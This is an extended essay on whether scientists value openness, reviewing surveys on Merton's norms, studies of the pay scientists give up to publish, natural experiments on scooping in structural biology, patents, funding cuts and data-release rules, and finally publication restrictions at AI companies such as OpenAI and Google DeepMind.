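According to BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, Melissa Anderson and her colleagues asked American scientists how far they agreed with Merton's norms, how far they followed them, and how far they thought other scientists did. The 3,247 respondents were early- or mid-career scientists with funding from the National Institutes of Health.

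In *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Anderson's group reported a substantial gap between ideals and behaviour, particularly when respondents described other scientists. On average, respondents thought others followed the counter-norms more than the norms. Those who saw their fields as competitive reported more counter-normative behaviour.

The respondents were among the colleagues other scientists had in mind, so they can't all have behaved better than their typical colleague. Some presumably judged their own behavior too favorably. They may also have known the reasons for their own refusals but not for their colleagues'. For example, a scientist might refuse a request because she is short of time, without the person she refused knowing why.

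Scientists can underestimate how willing their colleagues are to share. Bernd Pulverer, head of scientific publications at the European Molecular Biology Organization, told Physics World that he had expected biologists to be more guarded before publication than the 2018 survey found. Marie Thursby, one of the researchers who ran it, called the idea that biologists generally don't share "a myth".

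Such pessimism could reduce sharing. Twenty-eight per cent of the geneticists said they had held back partly because they thought others would not reciprocate, as Bicchieri's account of social norms would predict. *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) reports on focus groups in which 51 scientists blamed competition for a decline in free and open sharing. They may be right, but widespread belief in a decline could also help cause one.

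Respondents probably understate their own withholding, even in anonymous surveys, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. The second problem is severe in *Transparency in conducting and reporting research*, a 2023 survey of authors, reviewers and editors in many disciplines, which had a response rate of only 4.9 per cent. Ninety-five per cent of respondents supported properly citing all the data, code and materials used in a study, but only 21 per cent supported preregistration, or publicly recording a study's plan before starting it.

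### Why believers in openness withhold

In *American Scientist*'s report, 91 per cent of the geneticists agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers. But 51 per cent agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority, so at least 42 per cent agreed with both statements. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* summarizes a survey in which British academics gave similarly mixed answers. They leaned towards secretiveness, supported the norm of communism and strongly favoured protecting individual property rights.

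We would expect this from Mitroff's account, but the two beliefs need not conflict. A geneticist may think she should share everything, but only after publication. The questionnaire did not require her to specify when free sharing should begin.

Refusing to share published data is harder to excuse in this way. A scientist who says she supports openness but refuses anyway may sincerely regret it, or she may have expressed support only because ticking a box requires no sacrifice and she benefits when others share. Her answers to the questionnaire would be the same in either case.

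Anderson's group called the gap between ideals and behaviour a persistent source of stress for scientists. If scientists feel bad about their own secrecy, that would suggest they are committed to openness. But the gap was widest for other people's conduct, and a scientist who only wanted to use her colleagues' data would also be unhappy when they withheld it.

Comparing geneticists with and without industrial ties provides a slightly better test. Both groups were equally willing to share with other academics and equally likely to favour secrecy to protect priority. Their conduct differed a little more than their opinions. At professional conferences, 12 per cent of those with no ties to industry usually or always held back unpublished information, compared with 19 per cent of those who stood to gain personally from their ties. This fits the explanation based on interests, but the difference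 is small, and most geneticists with money at stake did not usually hold back.

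## Job offers and the price scientists put on publishing

A scientist can endorse openness in a questionnaire without giving up any pay, but she may have to accept a much lower salary to work for an employer that lets her publish. Economists have studied similar choices in other occupations, where employers usually have to pay more for dangerous work than for safe work requiring the same skills. They call the extra pay a compensating differential. Employers can likewise pay less when a job has features that workers like. The pay a scientist gives up for permission to publish therefore measures how much she values publishing.

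### Comparing offers made to the same person

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, considered two reasons a company might let its scientists publish. The scientists may want to publish, in which case the company can pay them less. Or the company may benefit, because scientists who take part in outside research hear about discoveries sooner. Those scientists could then be paid more, by bargaining for a share of the company's gains.

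In Stern's model, a scientist of ability γ earns γ(φβ − α) more at a company that allows publishing than at one that forbids it. Here α is the value she puts on publishing, β is what her publishing adds to the company's earnings, and φ is the share of that gain she can bargain for. Suppose γ is 1, publishing is worth $15,000 a year to her and $10,000 to the company, and she can get 40 per cent of the company's gain. At the company that allows publishing, she gives up $15,000 in salary for the right to publish but gets back $4,000 of the company's gain, so she earns $11,000 less. The difference in pay therefore understates how much she values publishing.

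A simple comparison of salaries could miss this discount, because jobs that permit publishing may go disproportionately to scientists who would earn high salaries anywhere. Stern expected more able scientists to benefit more from publishing, since a few people win most of the credit, and he expected companies that hire them to gain more by allowing it.

Suppose that Ann, whom every employer wants, gets two offers of $80,000 from companies that allow publishing and one of $100,000 from a company that forbids it. Ben gets one offer of $40,000 with publishing and two of $50,000 without. Both would have to give up a fifth of the higher salary to be allowed to publish. But the average offer is about $67,000 with or without publishing, which makes permission to publish appear free.

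Stern's solution was to compare offers made to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999, he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. He found them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website for biologists. They reported the details of each offer, including the salary and whether they could publish in journals and continue their current research. After excluding non-research jobs and people with only one offer, Stern had 66 biologists with 166 offers, only 123 of which had usable salary information.

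The table converts his main estimates into percentages. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Offers compared | Pay where publishing is allowed, relative to pay where it is forbidden | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | 3% higher | 28% lower to 47% higher |
| Offers to the same person | 24% lower | 38% to 5% lower |
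| Offers to the same person, adjusted for type of employer, promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | 16% lower | 31% lower to 2% higher |
| The same adjusted comparison, without academic jobs | 13% lower | 26% lower to 2% higher |

Stern summarized the discount as about 25 per cent. If one company offered a biologist $62,000, roughly the average salary in the survey, on condition that she not publish, she could expect about $47,000 from a company that let her publish. The discount appears only in comparisons between offers made to the same person, as in the example of Ann and Ben.

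### A large estimate from few offers

Biologists answered the question about publishing for 116 offers, and 91 per cent of those allowed it, so only about ten did not. Comparing each person's offers measures the discount directly only for people who received both kinds. The estimate of 25 per cent therefore depends on at most about ten people, and one or two unusual offers could have changed it considerably.

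Jobs that allow publishing also tend to offer other kinds of freedom. When Stern included several features of the research environment in the same analysis, the discount for permission to publish fell to about 6 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The discount for the freedom to continue one's own research was about 16 per cent. Some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay mainly so they could choose what they worked on.

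A broader measure is more convincing because it doesn't rely on the ten offers. The biologists rated each job's incentives to publish on a scale from one to five. Pay was about 7 per cent lower for each additional point, or 5 per cent lower among non-academic employers. Stern could not separate the effect of these incentives from that of permission to publish, but their combined effect suggests that scientists accept less money for jobs that let them take part in public science.

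Scientists who accept lower pay so that they can publish may not do so out of principle, since a reputation built by publishing could earn the money back later. Stern adjusted his salary comparisons for promotion prospects within the organization, but not for prospects elsewhere. In a separate analysis of how biologists ranked their offers, he did account for each job's overall effect on their careers. Better-paid jobs still tended to rank lower for research quality and freedom to choose projects, but that analysis did not cover publishing.

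Stern was more cautious in the published version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Its abstract omits the 25 per cent figure and calls the relationship between pay and science "negative" rather than "strong negative". It also replaces "scientific ability" with "perceived ability", which is more accurate. Employers can pay only for the ability they see, and a person's offers may also be high because her specialty is in demand.

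### Asking scientists to name a price

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. They asked each candidate for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that were identical except in whether scientists could publish. If a candidate would accept $80,000 from a company that allowed publishing and $92,000 from one that did not, the candidate's price for giving up publishing was $12,000. *The Price of Silence*, their earlier report on 1,400 junior life scientists, had described this approach.

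This method avoids two problems in Stern's study. Every respondent considers a job without publishing, so the results don't depend on a few rare offers, and the imaginary jobs don't differ in other ways. But a student can ask for an extra $50,000 without risking an actual job, and one who has always published may not know how much she would miss it.

An average discount like Stern's hides enormous variation in the candidates' prices. Some would refuse to give up publishing at virtually any price, but more than a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay. In the earlier report, some scientists even seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

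The two studies seem hard to reconcile. If a third of the scientists heading for industry don't mind secrecy, and only a tenth of jobs require it, companies should be able to fill those jobs without paying extra. Stern's estimate could be too high. Companies may also be unable to tell which applicants are indifferent to publishing, or may want the applicants who care about it.

Sauermann and Roach's findings on ability support that last possibility. Candidates who considered themselves highly able, and those from leading institutions, asked for more money to give up publishing. Stern's biologists had all attracted at least two offers, so they may have been more able than most and cared more about publishing. Sauermann and Roach wrote that companies could save money by hiring people who care little about publishing, but might end up with less able scientists. They thought companies were unlikely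 to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

Top scientists are still expensive for companies that allow publishing. Suppose an outstanding candidate wants $100,000 with publishing and $125,000 without, while an average one wants $80,000 and $84,000. Allowing publication saves the company $25,000 on the outstanding candidate, but she still costs $20,000 more than the average one. Sauermann and Roach found this pattern among their candidates, which complicates the idea that openness lets companies hire talent at a discount.

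### Why the reason for publishing matters

Candidates who wanted recognition from peers or wanted to contribute to society asked for more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money asked for less. In *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann also found that, other things being equal, scientists who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge asked for more than those who valued it mainly as "a currency in the labor market."

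The difference makes sense if an employer can compensate for some losses more easily than others. A scientist who publishes to get a better job later loses future income when her employer forbids publishing, and a higher salary can make up for that. Money is poor compensation for a scientist who wants other researchers to have her results, because they still won't have them.

This is some of the more direct evidence that scientists value openness in itself, since it connects their reasons to the sacrifice they say they would make. But the scientists reported both the reasons and the prices themselves, so someone who wanted to appear principled could claim a noble motive and name a high price to match. Following the same people into the job market and recording which offers they turned down would make the comparison stronger.

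Scientists' motives for publishing also affect how long an employer can keep paying them less. Sauermann and Roach pointed out that scientists who accept lower pay to build a reputation may later use that reputation to demand a raise or leave. Those who mainly want recognition might also switch from papers to patents if their colleagues came to admire patents as much, but a patent would probably not satisfy someone who valued sharing results for its own sake.

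### Who chooses a company

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students about matters such as independence, publishing, recognition and basic research. Students who preferred to work in industry had a weaker "taste for science", cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to practical use. This is evidence of selection bias in who companies hire, which makes company and university scientists hard to compare.

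*Academia or Industry?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2024), a preliminary paper, followed more than 3,000 people with STEM doctorates from graduate school into employment. The preferences they had stated as students, rather than their ability, explained who went into industry and who became tenure-track faculty. This suggests that people did not generally go to companies because they had failed to get academic jobs. Among those who stayed in universities, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track post.

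Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025), in *Matching or Clashing*, surveyed 469 scientists in Germany and checked their careers about three and a half years later. Scientists who intended to leave academia were the most likely to join a company, especially if they had received an offer from one. Those with an offer but no intention of leaving were the least likely to go. The researchers had expected scientists with neither an offer nor an intention to leave to be the least likely.

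These reluctant scientists turned down real opportunities, which is better evidence than answers about a hypothetical salary. But a university post offers much besides publication, including control over one's research and sometimes a permanent job. Their refusal suggests that it is hard to pay some scientists enough to leave academic life, and openness may be only a small part of what they want to keep.

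Working in industry can also change what scientists care about. Sauermann and Stephan (2011), in *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science*, note that scientists with little freedom may come to value it less, and that higher pay may lead scientists to value money more. A survey of students cannot detect these changes. A scientist who would have demanded much higher pay to give up publishing at 28 might ask for no extra pay at 40, after years without publishing.

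Sauermann and Stephan compared industrial and academic science using a survey of more than 5,000 life and physical scientists. The nature of the work explained part of the difference in how the two groups disclosed their results, since applied research has more commercial value to protect. But important differences remained after they allowed for the type of work, which supports Dasgupta and David's distinction between science and technology.

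### Why companies let their scientists publish

Companies differ widely in how they treat publication. Stern described the biotechnology company Genentech as resembling a university biology department, with scientists who worked with academics and earned promotion through their outside reputations. An executive at another company asked, "why should I let my people publish?" and called publishing a waste of time that they could spend looking for new drugs. Publishing can also help competitors. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, analysed this tension as a bargain between companies and their scientists.

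Recruitment is one reason to accept that risk. Another is what the economist Nathan Rosenberg called a "ticket of admission" to outside science. Anyone can read a published paper, but to hear about important work early and judge it well, a company needs employees who take part in the field. Stern cited research by Diana Hicks for the view that letting at least some staff take part is an efficient way to get access to outside science. Scientists with good reputations are especially useful because colleagues invite them to conferences, write papers with them and ask them to review new findings.

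A company's gains from access are hard to separate from its gains from hiring. Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn found that drug companies that encouraged publication were about 40 per cent more productive in research. Stern calculated that if such a company paid its scientists 20 per cent less, and salaries made up two-thirds of its research spending, it could employ nearly 15 per cent more scientists of the same ability. That would account for about 40 per cent of the measured productivity advantage. Some of the rest might come from attracting better scientists.

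In a 2011 working paper, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach doubted that companies could count on such savings, because many applicants would not take a pay cut to publish. A company that wanted the benefits of publication might have to pay its scientists to write papers. In that case the employer would want more openness than the scientists, the reverse of the usual assumption. A company's publications are therefore weak evidence that its scientists are committed to the openness norm.

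### Publishing as a way to recruit AI researchers

In 2016 Apple, a company well known for secrecy, decided to let its artificial-intelligence researchers publish. The research on biologists suggests why a rich company might do this instead of just offering higher salaries. If the best candidates also value publishing most, a secretive company has to pay the most to hire them, and some may refuse at any salary. Apple may also have wanted better access to outside research, so its decision alone doesn't show how much its recruits valued openness.

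Stern's 25 per cent would be a poor guide to the price for AI researchers. The job offers to his biologists averaged about $62,000, and a researcher who already earns several times that may need a much larger sum before extra money matters to her. But if she owns shares in her employer, she profits from any lead that secrecy protects, so she may ask for less.

The pay scientists will give up to publish also depends on whether other employers allow publishing. When most leading laboratories publish, a researcher who joins a secretive one falls behind her peers in reputation and can reasonably ask for higher pay. If many laboratories restrict publication, as several later did, she loses less by joining one of them and has fewer open laboratories to choose from. The extra pay for secrecy could then shrink or disappear even if researchers cared about openness as much as before.

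### What a price can reveal

Most of us put some price on things we sincerely value. A miner who takes a dangerous job for higher pay still values his safety. The extra pay a scientist would require to give up publishing is a rough measure of how much she values it compared with her other needs.

The view that scientists resist secrecy out of self-interest fits the candidates who would give up publishing for no extra pay and those who want compensation only for the lost career benefits. It fits less well with those who ask for more because others would lose access to their results, and with those who would refuse almost any offer. If we can believe their answers, such people exist, but they seem less common among the scientists companies are most likely to hire.

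The salary a scientist gives up for permission to publish, even if large, is an imperfect measure of how much she values openness. Permission to publish lets her choose what to disclose and brings her credit when she does. A biologist who gives up $15,000 a year for the right to publish may still refuse to send a competitor the data behind her papers.

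## Natural experiments on scooping, patents and funding

Studies based on surveys and job offers mostly compare scientists who chose their own circumstances, so selection bias may affect the results. Natural experiments reduce this problem by comparing scientists after something outside their control, such as a rival's good luck or a government budget cut, changes conditions for some of them but not others. Because the scientists' values did not cause the change, those values are less likely to explain the difference between the groups.

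Some of these studies measure what scientists disclose, which helps show whether scientists stay open when rewards change. Others measure how much colleagues use a finding after its authors disclose it. Those studies show how much openness benefits science, but provide little evidence of how much scientists value it.

### What the loser of a race receives

The interest reading relies on the credit scientists get for being first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured this credit among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer, usually by the same method, so it is fairly clear when one has beaten the other.

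Journals require these scientists to upload their structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps each structure hidden until the paper appears, or for a year if none does. Hill and Stein looked for cases where two or more teams deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of their structures became public. The losing team had therefore finished its work without seeing the winner's structure. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

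In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited structures of the same protein complex a week apart in 2013. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine, but the archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in *Science*, and Leiden in the much less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

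Scooped teams were only slightly less likely to publish, but they were about 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years. The average winner had 29 citations, so a typical loser would have had about 23, or 44 per cent of the pair's combined citations. In models of scientific competition, including Heesen's, the loser usually gets nothing.

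Winners came from North America, Europe and highly ranked universities somewhat more often than losers did, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the estimates. The losers therefore probably suffered because they came second rather than because they were weaker teams.

Reputation also affected how much credit the winner received. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65 per cent of the two laboratories' combined citations. When the obscure laboratory won, it received only 46 per cent, although the structures were of similar quality.

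Losing also seemed to harm scientists' later careers. Hill and Stein found that papers losers published in the five years after the race received 20 per cent fewer citations than winners' later papers, excluding the papers from the race itself. The gap was 34 per cent for early-career scientists and 16 per cent for more experienced ones. Early-career losers were also 12 per cent less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences during those years. Supervisors who said in surveys that they withheld results to protect their students were therefore worried about a real risk.

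### Exaggerated fears

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 respondents estimated the chance that a rival would publish first and what would happen to their own paper if one did. The table compares their answers with the archive's records. The middle column covers races in which the losing team learned early that it had lost and at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, since these are most like the imagined race.

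| | All projects or races | Most comparable cases | What biologists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped project is published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Loss of citations | 21% | 14% | 59% |

These errors compound. A biologist who expects a 27 per cent chance of losing 59 per cent of her citations should expect an average loss of about 16 per cent, but the figures for the most comparable cases imply a loss of about 1 per cent. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, that scientists think the consequences "are catastrophic when they're probably not".

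Only 9 per cent of the biologists invited to the survey replied, and those most worried about being scooped may have been the most likely to reply. Some respondents may also have counted rivals whose work overlapped with theirs in ways the archive does not record. But if scientists overestimate the danger to this extent, some of their secrecy is a mistake even in terms of their own interests. Better information might then make them more open without any change in their values or rewards.

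The low risk of being scooped does not show that sharing early would be safe, because structural biology is a secretive field. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. Researchers might be scooped more often if they talked more freely.

Evidence from an earlier stage of research suggests that disclosure does help rivals. Hill and Stein found that teams that had collected their data but not finished their structures when a competitor's structure appeared took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams that had already deposited their work. They tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that relies on a similar known structure, which the winner had often just provided. This supports an assumption of the two-step race described earlier,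 that a scientist who publishes the first step makes the next one easier for her competitor.

### Editors and the penalty for coming second

Scooped papers receive fewer citations mostly because they appear in less prominent journals. In races where both papers reached a ranked journal, the scooped paper received 16 per cent fewer citations than its rival. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal each paper appeared in, the gap fell to 4 per cent. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* published some scooped papers, but 90 per cent of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

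Editors could therefore reduce the penalty for being scooped, and some have tried. In 2018 *PLoS Biology* announced that it would consider papers that confirmed or extended a recently published study. Its editors wrote that "summiting Everest second is still an incredible achievement". Another publisher would give Hill and Stein its submission dates only if it was not named, because it did not want public evidence that it published scooped work.

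Protecting the runner-up should make scientists more willing to share early results, because they have less to lose if somebody else finishes first. But it also reduces what they gain by publishing quickly, which weakens the priority rule's reward for disclosure. Hill and Stein did not test which effect is larger.

### What scientists leave undone

Competition can also affect the quality of what scientists disclose. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model a scientist's choice of how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the project but gives rivals more opportunity to publish first. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

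To test this prediction, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what scientists knew about it before they started, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins near the top of this scale were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins near the bottom. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and those structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on technical measures of quality.

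To check whether the lower quality of work on important proteins was due only to their being harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which the federal government funds to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about priority, and only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent of everyone else's. Difficulty alone should have lowered the quality of their work on important proteins just as much, but the decline was smaller, which suggests that competition was partly responsible. In a separate experiment, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and carry out fewer checks when told that a project was very competitive.

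Other scientists often repair the rushed structures later, but this usually takes a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

The structural-genomics groups put their structures in a public archive even though most of the structures never lead to a paper, so scientists can evidently maintain open research without a race for credit. But their funders pay them to deposit structures, so we cannot infer that they are more committed to openness than their colleagues.

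### Patents on published findings

A scientist can publish a discovery and still limit what other people do with it. In *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, Murray and Stern (2005) tested whether patents have this effect. They studied 340 research articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999, of which 169 described discoveries that their authors had also patented.

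The patent office granted these patents on average just over three years after the paper came out. Until then, other scientists could read the paper but usually did not know that a patent was coming, because the office kept applications secret at the time. Murray and Stern could therefore compare how often scientists cited the same paper before and after the grant. Citations normally rise and fall with a paper's age, so Murray and Stern used the unpatented articles to estimate how often scientists would have cited the paper without a patent.

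After the grant, citations fell by 9 to 17 per cent relative to that estimate. (The published version, Murray and Stern (2007), gives about 10 to 20 per cent.) The gap widened to more than 25 per cent by the fourth year. Murray and Stern suggest that between one in eleven and one in six researchers who would have built on a paper gave up a project because of the patent.

The fall in citations was concentrated among papers whose authors all worked in universities or other public institutions. Murray and Stern think readers already expected companies to patent their work, so a company's patent was not news. Their explanation for the fall fits this pattern, but not their finding that citations to papers about research tools fell no more than citations to other papers. Critics of patents worry most about these tools, which many laboratories need.

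Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. A scientist who kept using a patented method without a licence might avoid citing it so as not to draw attention to that use. In that case, the patent would have reduced citations more than it reduced research.

The authors who took out patents had also published their findings for anyone to read, so none of this shows that they were less committed to openness. But they had rejected common ownership, which a survey question about publication alone would not have revealed.

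### Engineered mice and Celera's genes

In the early 1980s Philip Leder of Harvard Medical School and his colleague Tim Stewart created the Oncomouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer. They described it in a journal in 1984, and Harvard received a broad patent in 1988. The chemical company DuPont, which had helped to fund Leder's laboratory, held the exclusive licence. Murray and Stern recount that DuPont claimed royalties on discoveries that other scientists made with the mouse, wanted to review their papers before publication and restricted the informal sharing of mice between laboratories.

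Mouse geneticists were outraged. Harold Varmus and other senior scientists met in 1992 to organize opposition, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported a non-profit repository to distribute engineered mice. But DuPont's terms still applied to the Oncomouse. Varmus kept campaigning after he became director of the NIH, and in 1999 the NIH and DuPont reached an agreement that removed the main restrictions on academic research.

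The geneticists spent years defending a custom of sharing that DuPont had broken, but they also badly wanted the mice. Their protest is therefore good evidence that scientists will enforce openness against an outsider, though we can infer little from it about whether they would share a valuable mouse of their own.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) used the NIH's agreements as another natural experiment, comparing research on mice covered by the agreements with research on other engineered mice. When access became easier, new researchers began working with the affected mice and took the research in more varied directions. Scientists did not create fewer new mice as a result. This matters because the usual defence of restrictions is that people will stop inventing things if they have to share them.

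The economist Heidi Williams found a similar effect for genes. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. It charged companies for access to its data and used contracts to restrict what others could do with it. The restrictions on each gene lasted only until the public project sequenced that gene too, at most about two years later. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Williams compared genes that Celera had held with genes that had always been public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent, and the gap persisted after the data became free.

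Celera might have sequenced less promising genes, although Williams took several approaches to rule this out. Her result also does not extend to gene patents. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research, on average. The difference may arise because a patent requires its owner to disclose the invention, while Celera could make people sign a contract before they saw its data, but these studies do not establish this.

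The research on mice and genes shows that even a short period of withholding can harm science considerably. This gives scientists a reason to value openness, but it is not evidence that they do.

### When public money is cut

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He, Howell and colleagues studied what happens when the same scientists lose public money. They linked grant records from 22 American universities to publications, patents and census data, and focused on researchers whose narrow fields had large, temporary cuts in federal funding. The cuts affected whole fields, so an individual's attitude to openness is unlikely to have caused them.

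After a cut in federal funding, researchers published less and patented more. The lost publications tended to be more basic and of higher quality than average. The additional patents were cited less and more often belonged to private companies. Private funding rose, replacing part of the lost money.

These results broadly fit the interest reading. Selection bias cannot easily explain them, since the same people changed their output when their funding changed. But scientists with less money also do less research, so some of the papers are probably missing because the experiments were never done. Contracts also often give sponsors the patents from research they fund, whatever the scientists would prefer.

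Publication counts also leave out the choices that would best show scientists' commitment to openness. One scientist might accept a company's money along with a clause that lets it block her papers. Another might refuse the clause, lose the money and close half her laboratory. Both would publish less, although the second would have sacrificed a lot for openness. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which contracts scientists turned down and what they bargained for in the ones they signed.

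Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2015), in *Delay and Secrecy*, measured withholding more directly by surveying academics in Germany. Those with industry sponsors reported more delayed publication and more secrecy than those without. This fits the American evidence, but it is a correlation, with the same risk of selection bias as the earlier survey results on industrial funding. The American study makes a convincing case for causation but did not measure withholding directly. Together, the two studies make it likely that moving from public to private funding reduces disclosure, but they do not show how willingly scientists disclose less.

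### Openness as a condition of funding

Funders and journals can also require openness, which reverses the usual experiment. If scientists already want to share, the requirement should meet little resistance and barely change what they do.

The Protein Data Bank spent decades trying to persuade crystallographers, the scientists who determine most protein structures, to share their data. It tried direct appeals, public cajoling and even prize drawings, according to Hill and Stein. Crystallographers had an honour system that discouraged them from taking up projects others had already started, but it broke down as the field grew. From the early 1990s most journals made deposit a condition of publication, and in 1998 *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals required authors to release structures at the same time as their papers. The archive is now a nearly complete record of the field.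 Crystallographers shared their data when they had to in order to publish, and even then they insisted on a compromise that kept it hidden until publication.

At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed that sequencing centres should automatically release stretches of DNA sequence longer than 1,000 bases, preferably within 24 hours. The centres should also submit finished sequences to public databases immediately and make all their human sequence freely available. Scientists would therefore release their data long before they could write a paper about it.

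The proposal came from John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, who had already shared data quickly in their work on the genome of a small worm. In *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of what became known as the Bermuda Principles, Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) argue that daily release helped laboratories coordinate their work and find errors. Its supporters also hoped to stop anyone from patenting the genome piece by piece.

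Sulston and Waterston adopted rapid sharing before any funder required it, which is better evidence of commitment than compliance with a rule. But they may have had less to lose than most scientists. Both ran very large sequencing centres, and their credit depended more on completing the genome than on publishing any one gene. A small laboratory that had spent years looking for a disease gene would have lost far more by releasing its sequence overnight.

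Craig Venter, who later led Celera, and Mark Adams, his colleague at a private research institute in Maryland, objected in *Science* that funders should not force researchers to release unreviewed raw data. Germany, France and Japan had existing or planned data-access policies that conflicted with the principles. They had to make exceptions to stay in the project, because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about 90 per cent of the human sequencing.

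The principles are therefore clear evidence that funders can make scientists more open than they would otherwise be. They are weaker evidence that scientists believed in openness, because a laboratory that released its data every night may have agreed with Sulston or may simply have wanted to keep its grant. At a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, funders and scientists reaffirmed the policy of early release and asked users of the data to let its producers publish the first full analysis.

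## Publication and withholding at machine-learning laboratories

Machine-learning researchers at large companies once published much as academics did, but since about 2018 several of these companies have restricted publication. Most researchers had no say in the change, so their response is a rough test of how much they valued openness. It is less reliable than the natural experiments on scooping and grants because the companies chose when to change their rules, and they did so while salaries, competition and fears about the technology were all increasing.

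### What a laboratory can keep back

A company with a new AI model can release or withhold at least six things separately. Findings are results, such as a test score or a mathematical proof. Methods include the model's design and how the company trained it. Training data is the text and other material the model learned from, and code is the software for training or running it. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model without the company's help. Access is permission to use the model on the company's own computers, where the company can monitor that use and withdraw the permission.

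Companies often announce a finding long before they explain their methods. In 2024 Google DeepMind said that its AlphaProof model had solved three difficult competition problems in mathematics, but Scientific American reports that the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. DeepMind got credit immediately, but outside researchers could not yet build on the work. The mathematician Jim Portegies blamed commercial interest for this kind of secrecy.

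### OpenAI's two reasons

In 2018, before it had much to sell, OpenAI said in its charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It did not mention competitors as a reason to publish less.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, OpenAI withheld further details of the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The company cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

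Competition and safety are hard to separate as reasons for withholding because they apply to the same details. A good training method would help a rival company build a competing product and a careless or malicious group build a powerful model. But competition explains some of the omissions better than safety does. A competitor can use a model's size to estimate what it cost, but nobody can learn from the size how to build it. OpenAI did not say which details it would have published if safety had been its only concern.

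OpenAI acknowledged that openness had value, and planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". It would hardly have needed to justify itself if it thought it owed other scientists nothing, so the openness norm still had some influence, at least as something OpenAI expected its readers to believe in.

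### Google DeepMind's embargo

GPT-4 was a transformer, a type of model that Google researchers had described in a 2017 paper. Google had therefore published the basis of a competitor's most famous product. A takes the same risk in the two-step race when she publishes step 1. Here, the reward for the later step was a very large market.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind was withholding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication.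 One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

New models appear every few months, so a six-month embargo may remove much of a paper's value to competitors while still letting its authors claim some credit. The delay also exposes the authors to being scooped, which harms them much more than the company.

The embargo and some of DeepMind's other decisions look commercial. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the laboratory held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others. This is the selective disclosure that Antic and Pei's model predicts. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as protecting a trade secret. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to give OpenAI time to fix the problems.

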